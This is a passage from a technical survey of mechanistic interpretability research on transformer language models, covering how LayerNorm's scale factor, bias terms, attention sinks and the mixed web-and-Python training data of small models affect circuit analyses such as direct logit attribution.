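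They also think this part of self-repair is a side effect of the mathematics rather than something the model learned. They advise researchers either not to replace outputs with zeros or to hold LayerNorm fixed during the intervention. Holding it fixed won't correct for neurons that erase earlier outputs, which is another cause of self-repair and is related to the "memory management" reported in Nanda's four-layer GELU model.

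### Neurons that act through the scale factor

Some neurons seem to use the scale factor. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) studies neurons in the last MLP layer that have large output weights but almost no direct effect on the logits. Training normally penalises large weights, so these neurons are probably useful.

Entropy neurons, also called confidence neurons, write in directions that the unembedding matrix almost ignores. GPT-2 small has about a dozen such directions out of 768. Writing in them makes the residual vector longer without favouring any token. The final LayerNorm then divides by a larger number, which moves all the logits closer together. For example, if there are only two tokens, with logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. If a neuron makes the vector 50 per cent longer, the logits become 2.67 and 1.33 and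 the probability falls to 0.79. The first token is still the more likely, but the model is less confident. The neurons are named after entropy, which measures how spread out a probability distribution is.

To test this explanation, Stolfo and colleagues set each neuron to its average value and measured the change in loss, once with the final scale factor free to change and once with it fixed. They used 25,600 tokens of web text. Fixing the scale factor made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but it made a substantial difference for six entropy neurons, in some cases removing most of the effect. Direct logit attribution would therefore miss most of what these neurons do.

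The strongest neuron in GPT-2 small slightly increases the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong. It is also active during induction. When the researchers repeated a 100-token passage and kept the neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70 per cent. When they forced one induction head to attend to the first token, the neuron became much less active. So a full account of induction in GPT-2 small includes a step that works through the scale factor, although the attention pattern and the copying don't depend on it.

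The results in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B, which uses RMSNorm, were broadly consistent with those in GPT-2.

Newer and larger models may use the scale factor more generally. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, found that models including DeepSeek-V3, GPT-OSS and Qwen3-235B have a few residual stream coordinates that are unusually large for nearly all tokens. In models like these, the learned RMSNorm weight for such a coordinate can be very small, for example 0.006 where the average is 1, so most of the coordinate's influence comes from enlarging the scale factor.

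If one coordinate of a 1,000-coordinate vector is 30 and the others are 1, the root mean square is 1.38, so RMSNorm reduces the ordinary coordinates to 0.73. The large coordinate becomes 21.8 after the division, but only 0.13 after multiplication by a learned gain of 0.006. In folded weights, this coordinate looks unimportant because its row has been multiplied by 0.006, even though it reduces all the others by more than a quarter. If the coordinate's size hardly varies between tokens, it helps the fixed-scale approximation by making the scale factor more nearly constant. If the model varies the coordinate's size to control other components, the approximation hides that control.

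### Interference in attention

An attention head often needs only part of the residual vector. A previous-token head in GPT-2, for instance, needs the position but not the token. Its weights can select the position part, but LayerNorm has already divided that part by a number that depends on the whole vector, including the token part.

Menary, Kaski and Freitas (2024), in *Transformer Normalisation Layers and the Independence of Semantic Subspaces*, proved that vectors representing different kinds of information avoid this interference only if each has a fixed length and all are at right angles to one another. For the vectors a and b above, the scale factor is 5 whatever their directions, as long as their lengths stay the same and they remain at right angles. Models that add position vectors after LayerNorm avoid the problem for the purely positional part of an attention score, but not for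 the part that matches tokens.

Interference can make a head attend to a different token. Suppose an induction head gives the correct token a score of 10 and another token 9.5. If unrelated information at the correct token's position increases the scale factor there enough to lower its score by 6 per cent, to 9.4, the other token now has the higher score. Menary and colleagues call this circuit collapse. A change in the query's scale factor alone can't cause it, because both scores change by the same proportion.

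The researchers tested small transformers trained to add numbers. In their main model, 90 per cent of the attention-weighted vectors had lengths within 20 per cent of the median for their head, so lengths were fairly even but not constant. They then added random noise to the lengths of queries and keys. At a noise level of 11 per cent, 1 per cent of the highly concentrated attention patterns switched to another token. Two variants of the model reached the same rate at noise levels of 7.5 and 5.5 per cent.

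However, noise of only 1 per cent, applied to queries, keys and values in every layer at once, reduced accuracy by about 10 per cent or more. Most of the damage came from heads that spread their attention over several tokens. But the noise was artificial and independent between tokens, whereas a trained model may have learned to keep real interference small or harmless. The experiment measures how sensitive these addition models are to noise, and the researchers had not observed natural interference causing circuits to collapse.

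### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

If the scale factor hardly varied, a researcher could replace it with one constant for all texts, rather than a separate recorded value for each token, and fold LayerNorm away completely. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, had reason to think this might work, because the standard deviation varies little between texts except at the first token and at end-of-text tokens. But when he fixed all the LayerNorms in GPT-2 small at once, the loss either became undefined or stayed far above 20, while giving every vocabulary entry the same probability would produce a loss of 10.8.

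He then removed them gradually while fine-tuning the model on OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The procedure was as follows:

1. Fine-tune briefly with every LayerNorm in place.
2. Replace the LayerNorm before each MLP layer with a version that divides by a constant, one layer at a time.
3. Do the same for the inputs to queries and keys, and then for the inputs to values, which were more sensitive.
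4. Replace the final LayerNorm.
5. Remove the separate constants that the first token and end-of-text tokens had needed until then.

The loss jumped after many of the replacements, sometimes to about 20, and then recovered. The process used roughly 500 million tokens and took about two hours on one A100 GPU. The best model without LayerNorm had a loss of 3.000 on OpenWebText, compared with 2.966 for a model he fine-tuned in the same way but with LayerNorm. On The Pile, a more varied collection of text, the losses were 2.900 and 2.850. He estimates that reducing the model from 117 million parameters to 93 million would raise the loss by 0.05. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was 29.5 per cent against 30.0 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so this test isn't very informative for such a small model.

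Baroni and colleagues, including Heimersheim, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The original procedure didn't work reliably on larger models, so they added a second training objective that penalises differences in standard deviation between positions. They also updated the average standard deviation throughout fine-tuning and fixed each LayerNorm's constant only when they removed that LayerNorm. The table gives their losses on OpenWebText and on a version of The Pile that excludes sequences containing tokens not found in OpenWebText.

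| GPT-2 size | OpenWebText: original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without | Filtered Pile: original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.790 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.539 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.435 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.374 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

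For GPT-2 XL, the model without LayerNorm had a loss 0.025 higher than the best alternative on both datasets, which raises perplexity by about 2.5 per cent. Fine-tuning changes the loss by itself, so the fairer comparison is with fine-tuned models that keep LayerNorm. On the filtered Pile, removing LayerNorm raised the loss by about 0.06 in the two smaller models but only 0.01 to 0.02 in the two larger ones. Longer fine-tuning didn't eliminate the difference, so LayerNorm seems to give a small, lasting benefit.

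On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL had an average loss of 130 without LayerNorm, compared with 2.44 for the original, although the medians were 1.09 and 1.01. The loss was below 49 for at least 99.9 per cent of tokens, so the rest must have had an average loss above 100,000. Losses that large require enormous logits. The final LayerNorm normally prevents these by limiting the length of the vector that reaches the unembedding, but a constant divisor doesn't limit that length.

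Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026), in *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, explain why training can make this worse. Suppose the right token has a logit of 2 and its only rival has 0, which gives a loss of 0.13. Without a final LayerNorm, doubling the vector doubles the logits and reduces the loss to 0.02, so training pushes the vector to grow whenever the model is already right. A final LayerNorm prevents this because it cancels any change in the vector's length. When the model is wrong, a longer vector increases the loss. If the rival were the right token, doubling the same logits would increase the loss from 2.13 to 4.02.

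Another replication, *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026), starts from a GPT-2-scale model with sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can give tokens a weight of exactly zero. Replacing all 25 LayerNorms raised the OpenWebText loss by only 0.0087. However, the baseline is the model before 5,000 further steps of fine-tuning, so the extra training may have offset part of the increase caused by the replacement.

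### What changed inside the models

Removing LayerNorm reduced the error in direct logit attribution from 49 per cent to exactly zero. The error is necessarily zero with a constant divisor, because the attribution and the true direct effect are then the same calculation. Ordinary fine-tuning that kept LayerNorm left an error of 58 per cent.

Removing LayerNorm didn't make attribution patching more accurate, which was less predictable. In activation patching, researchers copy an internal vector from one prompt's run into another's and measure the change in output to find out which vectors matter. Attribution patching estimates that change from gradients, without running the model again for each vector. Nanda had called LayerNorm "a particularly thorny nonlinearity" for this method. Baroni and colleagues tested it on 480 prompts of the "Mary and John" type in GPT-2 small, copying the residual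 stream before each layer. The estimates were about as inaccurate without LayerNorm as with it, so most of the error probably comes from attention and the MLP layers.

The models also changed internally. In GPT-2 Medium with LayerNorm, the residual vector of the first token grows to a length of about 3,600, close to ten times that of other tokens. Without LayerNorm, its length stayed between about 300 and 500. The share of heads that gave the first token at least 30 per cent of their attention fell from 55 to 45 per cent.

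Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2 Medium disabled its confidence neurons. Baroni and colleagues found the same three leading neurons before and after removal, but setting them to their average values affected the loss only in the original model. The model without LayerNorm was also more confident, with average entropy down from 2.86 to 2.53. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose to 0.034. The reported figure for the original is 0.0019, but its confidence interval runs from 0.018 to 0.020, so the correct value is probably 0.019. The disabled confidence neurons may not explain all of the increase, since other parts of the model also receive less regular inputs.

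### Whether GPT-2 uses the scale factor

The removal experiments are strong evidence that a model of GPT-2's size can predict text almost as well without a scale factor for each token. The original GPT-2 may still have used these factors, since it failed when Heimersheim replaced them all with constants and recovered only through training that changed its weights.

The confidence neurons could also be important even if average loss increases only slightly. Hedging raises the loss a little on many tokens and lowers it a lot on a few, so removing it may barely change the average. GPT-2 XL's enormous losses on unusual text are a more extreme case of rare failures that a median wouldn't reveal.

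The confidence neurons are the most convincing evidence that standard models use the scale factor. Stolfo and colleagues measured the neurons' effect on real text with and without a fixed scale, and Baroni and colleagues then found that the neurons had no effect once the scale was constant. Self-repair shows that the scale factor responds to interventions, which matters for measurement, but the factor would respond even if the model had not learned to use it. The addition experiments show only that attention could be vulnerable.

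Heimersheim takes the success of fine-tuning as evidence that treating LayerNorm as linear probably doesn't hide important behaviour. This seems reasonable for questions about which token a head promotes, but the results on entropy neurons contradict it for questions about confidence. His constants failed at first, but that isn't evidence against the usual workaround, which uses each token's recorded scale factor and reproduces the original run exactly.

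A researcher can avoid the approximation by studying a version of GPT-2 without LayerNorm, but then has to check whether its circuits match those of the original. Heimersheim didn't know whether findings would transfer between the two models, and Baroni and colleagues recommend caution because the internals are similar but not identical.

### Attribution graphs

Attribution graphs, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, trace how a model reaches its output on one prompt. The researchers replace the MLP layers with auxiliary networks called cross-layer transcoders, whose features become nodes in the graph. An edge gives the linear effect of one feature on another. This effect is a single number only if any LayerNorm between the two features is linear, so the researchers fix the scale factors at their values on that prompt. Baroni and colleagues describe a constant scale as the most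 common choice among methods that break models into sparse features, although a few methods treat LayerNorm as a special case. Any graph from 2026 whose edges are calculated this way has the same limits.

A feature that acts like an entropy neuron would have only very weak edges to the logits, so a researcher who keeps only the strongest edges would probably discard it. The approximation also complicates checks on the graph, because suppressing a feature in the real model changes the scale factors. The measured effect can then differ from the edge weight even when the graph contains the right features. Running the check twice, once with the scale factors free to change and once with them fixed, would separate this error from others.

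### Small models trained without normalisation

Researchers who train their own small models can leave normalisation out from the start. Heimersheim gives TinyModel, a four-layer language model from 2024, as an example. Baroni and colleagues also mistakenly include Anthropic's 2021 models in this group, but those models apply LayerNorm before every layer.

*Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) compares small transformers with different kinds of MLP layer on arithmetic tasks. The models were trained without RMSNorm, which the paper calls standard practice in mechanistic interpretability. Adding RMSNorm preserved the qualitative patterns but reduced the differences between architectures. Removing components also separated the architectures more clearly in the models without RMSNorm. Self-repair may explain part of this, since a scale factor that falls when a component is removed masks some of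 that component's effect.

Kanavalau and colleagues tested a compromise in eight-layer language models with between 1 and 30 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They started training with RMSNorm and gradually replaced it with fixed scaling, while a penalty kept the final vectors at a steady length. The loss was about 0.7 to 1.5 per cent higher than normal when they kept only the final RMSNorm, and about 0.8 to 1.8 per cent higher when they removed that one as well. In these models, normalisation was useful mainly early in training.

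Training without standard normalisation from the start is harder in larger models. Qiu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter model with a tanh function in place of RMSNorm. Training failed at the normal learning rate, and at the best of the lower rates the final loss was about 0.25 higher than with RMSNorm. Adding learned gates, which gave the model another way to rescale its vectors, reduced the difference to 0.018. In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, a GPT-2-scale model trained from scratch with a substitute normalisation also did worse, by 0.11, than the model that was trained with LayerNorm and had it removed afterwards.

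These experiments use different data and different replacements, so they don't establish the size at which a model starts to need normalisation during training. A small model without normalisation can still be useful for studying how heads match and copy tokens, and it makes direct logit attribution exact. But it can't regulate its confidence through a scale factor, so it isn't a good stand-in for studying how GPT-2 or LLaMA does this.

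## Leaving out bias terms

A bias is the same vector in every text, but its effect can vary between texts, depending on where the model adds it. Bias terms look safer to leave out than LayerNorm because they are constant and make up only about 6,900 of the 7.1 million parameters in each layer of GPT-2 small.

### The effect of each bias

An attention head with biases computes the query W_Q x_i + b_Q and the key W_K x_j + b_K. Leaving LayerNorm aside, their dot product has four terms:

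(W_Q x_i)ᵀ W_K x_j + (W_Q x_i)ᵀ b_K + b_Qᵀ W_K x_j + b_Qᵀ b_K

The two terms with the key bias b_K don't contain x_j, so for a given query they add the same number to every score. This doesn't change the softmax output, so the key bias has no effect.

The query bias does change the attention pattern, because it adds the term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j to each score. This term depends on the token the head attends to but not on the token it attends from. Suppose b_Qᵀ W_K is (2, 0), the vector for "Mrs" is (1, 0) and the vector for "saw" is (0, 1). The query bias then adds 2 to the score of "Mrs" and nothing to the score of "saw", for every query. In the softmax, the extra 2 multiplies the weight of "Mrs" by about 7.4 before the weights are rescaled to add up to one. *Exploiting Biases in Attention for Transformers* (2026) proposes adding a term of this kind explicitly and interprets it as a gate on each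 token.

A value bias passes straight through the head, because the attention weights sum to one:

Σ_j A_ij (W_V x_j + b_V) = Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j + b_V

The head thus adds W_O b_V at every position, whatever it attends to. A researcher can move this constant into the layer's output bias without changing what the model computes. This matters for experiments that set a head's output to zero, because with the original weights they also delete the constant, and some of the damage may be unrelated to attention.

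Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, checked this algebra on trained models. In a version of RoBERTa-large that classified the sentiment of sentences with 96.4 per cent accuracy, they replaced the biases with random numbers between −5 and 5. Random key biases left the accuracy unchanged, but random query biases reduced it to 70.1 per cent and random value biases to 49.1 per cent, which is no better than guessing between two classes. They also trained GPT-2 small from scratch three times with key biases and three times without, and the average test losses were 2.9251 and 2.9250. Key biases are therefore redundant in these models, but a value bias can be essential even if it is simple to describe.

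The input bias of an MLP layer can't be replaced by a constant added after the nonlinear function, because it shifts each neuron's input before that function is applied. Suppose a neuron should respond only when two features are both present, and each feature is either 0 or 1. With the activation function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, ReLU(f_1 + f_2 − 1) does this, and the bias of −1 sets the threshold. Without the bias, the neuron stays at zero for each feature alone only if neither weight is positive, and then it also stays at zero when both features are present.

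Attention and MLP layers add their output biases to the residual stream as constants, which later layers take as input. A constant vector c in the stream becomes an extra query bias W_Q c in the next attention layer and shifts every neuron's threshold in the next MLP layer. Elhage and colleagues write that biases in attention-only models mostly multiply out to biases on the logits. This is correct for value and output biases along paths that lead to the unembedding through OV circuits, but a bias that reaches a query changes where heads attend.

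### Key biases with rotary positions

The key bias cancels only if its contribution is the same for every source position. In a rotary model that adds the bias before rotating the key, the contribution is

(W_Q x_i + b_Q)ᵀ R_{j−i} b_K

which varies with distance. With a rotation of 60 degrees per position, as in the earlier example, a key bias of (1, 0) adds 1 to the score of a query of (1, 0) at distance zero but −1 at distance three. The key bias makes this head prefer nearby tokens.

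Together, a query bias and a key bias give the term b_Qᵀ R_{j−i} b_K, which depends only on the distance between tokens. This is the sum-of-cosines pattern that Cheng and colleagues found in heads that attend a fixed number of tokens back. Biases would be an easy way to build such a head, but they can't be necessary, because Llama 3 has these heads and the standard Llama design has no biases. In Llama 3, the tokens' own queries and keys must supply nearly constant vectors in place of the biases.

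A key bias can also matter in a model that normalises its keys, even without rotary positions, because the bias changes each key's length by a different amount before the normalisation divides the key by that length.

| Bias | Effect with standard positional embeddings | Effect with rotary positions |
|---|---|---|
| Key | none | favours some distances |
| Query | favours some source tokens | favours some combinations of token and distance |
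| Value | adds a constant to the head's output | the same |
| Attention or MLP output | adds a constant to the residual stream | the same |
| MLP input | sets each neuron's threshold | the same |

### Testing the always-one coordinate

Elhage and colleagues justify leaving out biases by adding a coordinate that always equals 1, so that the bias b becomes an extra column of W:

[W b] (x, 1) = W x + b

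No layer writes to the extra coordinate, so it keeps its value throughout the model. Without normalisation, the trick works for every bias, including the thresholds of MLP neurons.

LayerNorm breaks it, because it centres and rescales the extra coordinate along with the rest. Take the residual vector (2, 0, −2, 0) and then one twice as long:

| Vector with the extra coordinate | Mean | Standard deviation | Extra coordinate after LayerNorm |
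|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0, −2, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| (4, 0, −4, 0, 1) | 0.2 | 2.56 | 0.31 |

This substitute contributes about half as much when the rest of the vector doubles, whereas a real bias would contribute the same amount. The substitute also slightly changes the other coordinates, because it affects the mean and standard deviation.

The rewriting is exact again if the researcher appends the 1 after each LayerNorm instead of carrying it in the residual stream. The 2021 equations leave out normalisation, so the argument holds for them. But it doesn't follow that a model trained without biases could learn the same functions as one trained with them.

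A model with ordinary LayerNorm can have biases in effect even if none of its matrices has one, because LayerNorm has its own learned bias. If the LayerNorm weight w is 0 and the bias b_ln is 1 for one coordinate, that coordinate always equals 1 in the next layer's input. The next matrix's column for that coordinate can then act as a bias, though this uses up one coordinate of the residual stream. This may apply to the Anthropic models of 2021, since they use LayerNorm.

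RMSNorm usually has no learned bias, so a model with RMSNorm can't use one to create a constant coordinate. It can still get a nearly constant coordinate by making one value very large. RMSNorm turns (100, 1, 1, 1) into about (2, 0.02, 0.02, 0.02), and (100, 2, 2, 2) into about (2, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04). The large coordinate comes out as about 2 both times, but the other coordinates at that token shrink to nearly zero. A model can do this without harm only at tokens whose content it doesn't use.

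### Word frequency in GPT-2's output bias

Folding gives GPT-2 small an output bias with one value for each vocabulary entry. The notebook from TransformerLens lists the extremes, which include 7.03 for the comma, 6.98 for " the", and −3.83 for " RandomRedditor", a token that hardly ever occurs in ordinary text. All else being equal, the bias would make " the" about 50,000 times as likely as " RandomRedditor".

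It also favours some names over others. " John" has a bias of 2.90 and " Mary" has 1.60, so all else equal, " John" is about 3.7 times as likely as " Mary". According to the notebook, this difference is about a third of the effect of the circuit that identifies the indirect object, which Wang and colleagues studied with sentences about Mary and John.

Two prompts in the notebook allow a rough check. For the prompt "After John and Mary went to the store ...", the logit for " John" is 4.28 higher than the logit for " Mary". When John gives the milk instead, the logit for " Mary" is 2.74 higher. If the circuit worked equally well in both directions, its effect would be the average, 3.51, and the output bias of 1.30 would be 37 per cent of that. The model's overall preference for " John" would be 0.77, so other components probably offset part of the bias.

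A researcher who used only the first prompt and ignored biases would therefore overestimate the circuit's contribution. Averaging over both versions removes the fixed preference. Patching activations between the prompts and measuring the change in the same logit difference also removes it, because the output bias is identical in both runs.

In *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023) studied the same bias in all four sizes of GPT-2. They averaged each model's predictions over 5,000 texts and compared the result with word frequencies in the training corpus, using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then removed the final LayerNorm bias without retraining the model.

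| GPT-2 size | KL divergence with the bias | Without it | Perplexity with the bias | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.14 | 0.83 | 19.4 | 65.9 |
| Medium | 0.14 | 0.34 | 14.6 | 21.3 |
| Large | 0.14 | 0.17 | 12.7 | 13.6 |
| XL | 0.14 | 0.17 | 11.4 | 12.1 |

Without the bias, GPT-2 small overestimates the probability of rare words and underestimates that of common ones, and its perplexity more than triples. The two largest models barely change, so they must store most of their word-frequency information elsewhere. The notebook's striking numbers come from the model size that relies most on this bias.

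The bias also changes with the training data. When Kobayashi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small on abstracts of machine learning papers, the rank correlation between the bias and word frequency in those abstracts rose from 0.38 to 0.62.

A model without biases can store word frequency in its embeddings. If every token embedding contains the same vector c, the direct path from embedding to unembedding adds W_U c to the logits at every position. This term acts as an ordinary output bias, except that it varies with the scale factor if the model uses normalisation. Removing the explicit bias from a small model moves the frequency information into the tables that researchers read, where it may look like a relationship between particular pairs of tokens. Subtracting the average row or column from such a table would make the frequency effect easier to identify.

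### Attention sinks and very large activations

A head's attention weights must add up to one even when no token is relevant. Language models often put most of this attention on the first token, a pattern called an attention sink. The induction heads of the 2021 models do this when the current token has not appeared earlier in the text. If the value vector at the sink is close to zero, the head writes almost nothing. Otherwise it writes much the same vector in every text, as a value bias would.

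Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, connected attention sinks with a few very large values in the residual stream. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest is about 2,600, while the median activation magnitude is 0.2. These "massive activations" occur in two fixed coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. When the researchers set four of them to zero in one layer, perplexity on WikiText rose from 5.47 to infinity. Setting the same four to their average values left perplexity at 5.47. The model depends on these values but not on how they vary between texts, so they act like a bias.

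Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain how normalisation makes this possible. As in the example with (100, 1, 1, 1), only the few large coordinates of such a token remain sizeable after RMSNorm, so its key is almost the same in every text. They call these nearly constant vectors implicit parameters. In Llama 2 7B, 99.65 per cent of the vocabulary develops massive activations when placed at the start of a text. The first token can attend only to itself, so every attention head applies a fixed linear map to it.

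The evidence doesn't support the idea that models develop these structures because developers left out the biases. GPT-2 has ordinary biases on its queries, keys and values, yet it also has massive activations and a strong sink. Sun, Chen and colleagues got rid of the massive activations in a small GPT-2 model by giving each head an extra learned key k′ and value v′, as though the text contained one more token. The weight on this entry depends on the query, so a head can withdraw a different amount of attention from the real tokens at each position, which none of GPT-2's ordinary biases make possible.

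Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, separated the effects of the extra key and the extra value. They call the extra key a "key bias", but it is different from the additive bias that cancels in the softmax. The percentages below are the percentages of heads that have a sink.

| Change to attention | Sink on the first token (%) | Sink on the extra entry (%) | Validation loss |
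|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.18 | none present | 3.73 |
| Extra learned key and value | 0.04 | 72.76 | 3.72 |
| Extra learned key, value fixed at zero | 0.00 | 73.34 | 3.72 |
| Learned constant added to the head's output | 17.53 | none present | 3.73 |

The extra key takes over the sink even when it contributes nothing to the output, whereas an output constant makes almost no difference. When the researchers fixed the extra value at a large nonzero vector, the sink moved back to the first token. These models seem to need somewhere to put spare attention more than they need a constant in the output. This is evidence against explaining sinks by the original reading of massive activations as a way to add constants. In the experiments by Gu and colleagues, the sink moved to the extra entry rather than disappearing, but the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) describes it as eliminated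 and treats the GPT-2 experiment as confirmation that it is an implicit bias.

Gu and colleagues also replaced the softmax with a separate sigmoid for each score, so the weights no longer had to add up to one. The share of heads with a sink fell to 0.44 per cent. In models with 1 billion parameters, it fell from 45.11 to 2.46 per cent, and the loss was slightly higher, at 3.10 instead of 3.07.

In GPT-2, the attention sink depends partly on the query biases. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026) traces the sink in the smallest model, using 300 passages of ordinary language, mathematics and code. The first-layer MLP turns the first token's position vector into a vector with three very large coordinates. The key weights in later layers map these coordinates onto a direction that matches the query biases, so the attention-score term b_Qᵀ W_K x_j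 is unusually large for the first token.

They measured the average attention that tokens in the second half of each passage paid to the first position:

| Intervention | Attention to the first position |
|---|---|
| None | 0.563 |
| Set all query biases to zero | 0.251 |
| Give the first token the second position's vector | 0.017 |
| Set the first token's embedding to zero | 0.561 |
| Remove the key weights for the three large coordinates | 0.367 |
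| Remove the key weights for three random coordinates | 0.563 |

The query bias accounts for more than half of the sink, while the identity of the first token accounts for almost none of it. An analysis of GPT-2 that left out query biases would get much of the model's attention wrong. But Ran-Milo and colleagues point out that models without query biases, without MLP layers or without position vectors also form sinks. They suggest that a constant feature in the residual stream could replace the query bias.

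The small models use position vectors only to compute queries and keys, so the MLP layers never receive them and the circuit in GPT-2 can't form in the same way. A query bias could instead act directly on the position vector in the key, or the head could detect the special token that starts every text.

Small models may also differ in how strongly they form sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 7 billion parameters and found sinks in 46 per cent of heads with heads of size 128, but in only 4.1 per cent with heads of size 8. Replacing the MLP layers with more attention layers raised the share to 73.9 per cent. A small attention-only model with reasonably large heads is therefore likely to have sinks, though the experiment doesn't establish this for models of one or two layers.

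The same experiments show that massive activations and sinks can occur separately. Adding an RMSNorm at the end of each layer reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the share of heads with a sink hardly changed, at 44.7 per cent. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) offers another explanation for massive activations, which is that they limit the gradients that flow back through the sink token during training. If so, they need not be useful as constants when the model learns them, even if the trained model later depends on them.

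### Biases in current models

Namazifar and colleagues noted in 2023 that some developers had dropped biases from weight matrices and LayerNorm because training became more stable. Sun, Canziani and colleagues give equations for the Llama family with no biases in the attention, MLP, normalisation or output layers, and say that Llama's design strongly influenced later open models such as Qwen and Mistral. Equations without biases therefore describe Llama better than they describe GPT-2.

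Some open-weight models still have bias terms. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 has them on queries, keys and values, according to public descriptions, and its key biases affect attention because it uses rotary positions. Alibaba removed these biases in Qwen3, when it began to normalise queries and keys. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models have biases in their attention layers and a learned sink score for each head. These details change between releases, so it is safest to check the configuration file and code of the exact model. Developers of closed models rarely publish them.

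A learned sink of this type adds a constant s to the denominator of the softmax. Writing score_ij for the usual attention score,

A_ij = exp(score_ij) / (exp(s) + Σ_k exp(score_ik))

The weights on the real tokens now add up to less than one, so the value bias's contribution to the head's output varies with the attention scores. If two tokens have scores of 0 and s is also 0, their weights add up to 0.67 and the bias contributes 0.67 b_V. If both scores rise to 2, the weights add up to 0.94 and the bias contributes 0.94 b_V. Moving the value bias into the layer's output bias is exact in GPT-2, but it would change the outputs of such a model.

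## Training on a mixture of web text and Python code

Training data determines which circuits are useful for a transformer to learn, even though it isn't part of the architecture. A model trained partly on Python may develop attention heads that a model trained only on novels wouldn't, so a researcher who studies just one model can mistake an effect of its data for a general fact about transformers.

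### Two kinds of text

The web text used to train Nanda's small models comes from C4, a collection of filtered web pages. The mixture is 80 per cent C4 and 20 per cent Python according to TransformerLens, but about 83 and 17 per cent according to Nanda in *c4-code-20k*. This means roughly 3.7 to 4.4 billion of the 22 billion training tokens were Python.

The Python code comes from the cleaned version of CodeParrot, a collection of files from GitHub. The cleaning removed exact duplicates, auto-generated files and files with very long lines.

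*c4-code-20k* is a sample of 10,000 texts from each source. The Python files contain about 22 million tokens and the web pages about 5 million, so the average Python file is more than four times as long as the average web page. In the training mixture, only about one text in twenty was a Python file.

Nanda warns that the sample doesn't have the same proportions as the training data. About 81 per cent of the sample's tokens are code. Researchers often label neurons and sparse autoencoder features by reading the texts that activate them most strongly. If a neuron responds equally to code and prose, about four-fifths of its top examples in this sample will still be code, and a researcher could wrongly call it a code neuron.

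The web pages contain very little code, because C4's creators tried to remove it. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) describes how they cleaned a web crawl from April 2019. They deleted every page that contained a curly bracket, because curly brackets are common in programming languages and rare in prose. They also deleted every line that mentioned "Javascript", mainly to get rid of warnings about enabling it.

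C4's filter for curly brackets misses much Python, but a second rule removes most of it by keeping only lines that have at least three words and end in a full stop, question mark, exclamation mark or closing quotation mark. The line `return size + 1` fails because it doesn't end in one of these marks, though `name = "Mary"` would pass.

These filters also remove many pages that mix prose with code. A single curly bracket is enough to exclude a programming tutorial or a mathematics page that shows its LaTeX source. Nanda's mixture therefore consists of English prose and Python files, and English appears alongside code mainly in the Python comments.

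### Digits and spaces

Nanda's models use a modified version of the GPT-NeoX-20B tokenizer. According to *gpt neox tokenizer digits*, the modification deletes every token that contains two digits in a row, so "2013" becomes 2, 0, 1, 3. This was meant to make arithmetic easier to learn and, hopefully, easier to interpret, but it also makes dates and other numbers in ordinary text harder to predict.

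Splitting numbers into digits also creates more repeated token pairs. If "2013" occurs twice, the pairs 2–0, 0–1 and 1–3 each occur twice, whereas a tokenizer with a single token for "2013" would produce no pairs inside the number. But digit pairs are less reliable than word pairs for predicting the next token, because there are only ten digits and a "2" may soon appear again with a different token after it. Findings about how these models copy numbers may not apply to GPT-2, whose tokenizer keeps many groups of digits together.

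The tokenizer also has special tokens for runs of spaces, so indented code takes fewer tokens. Some of these are duplicates that may never have occurred in training, so their embeddings may never have received a useful training signal. A researcher who averages a measurement over the whole vocabulary should leave the duplicates out.

A later release of the software that reads the tokenizer file caused another problem with the space tokens. Conmy fixed it in *alternative neel tokenizer* by removing them from the file's list of added tokens. Before reproducing a result on indented code, researchers should check that runs of spaces are still tokenized as they were in training.

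### The docstring circuit

Code is convenient for interpretability because the next token often has a single right answer. In ordinary prose, many continuations are reasonable, so it is harder to tell whether a small model has learned a rule. Researchers have also trained weight-sparse models, in which most weights are zero, on Python.

Python functions often begin with a docstring, a description that may list the function's arguments. Suppose a function begins "def f(load, size, files, last)", and its docstring has lines starting ":param load" and ":param size". After the next ":param", the correct next word is "files".

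In *A circuit for Python docstrings in a 4-layer attention-only transformer*, Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) found the docstring task by searching code for tokens that Nanda's four-layer attention-only model predicted much better than a similar three-layer model. The four-layer model predicted the right argument in about 75 per cent of cases.

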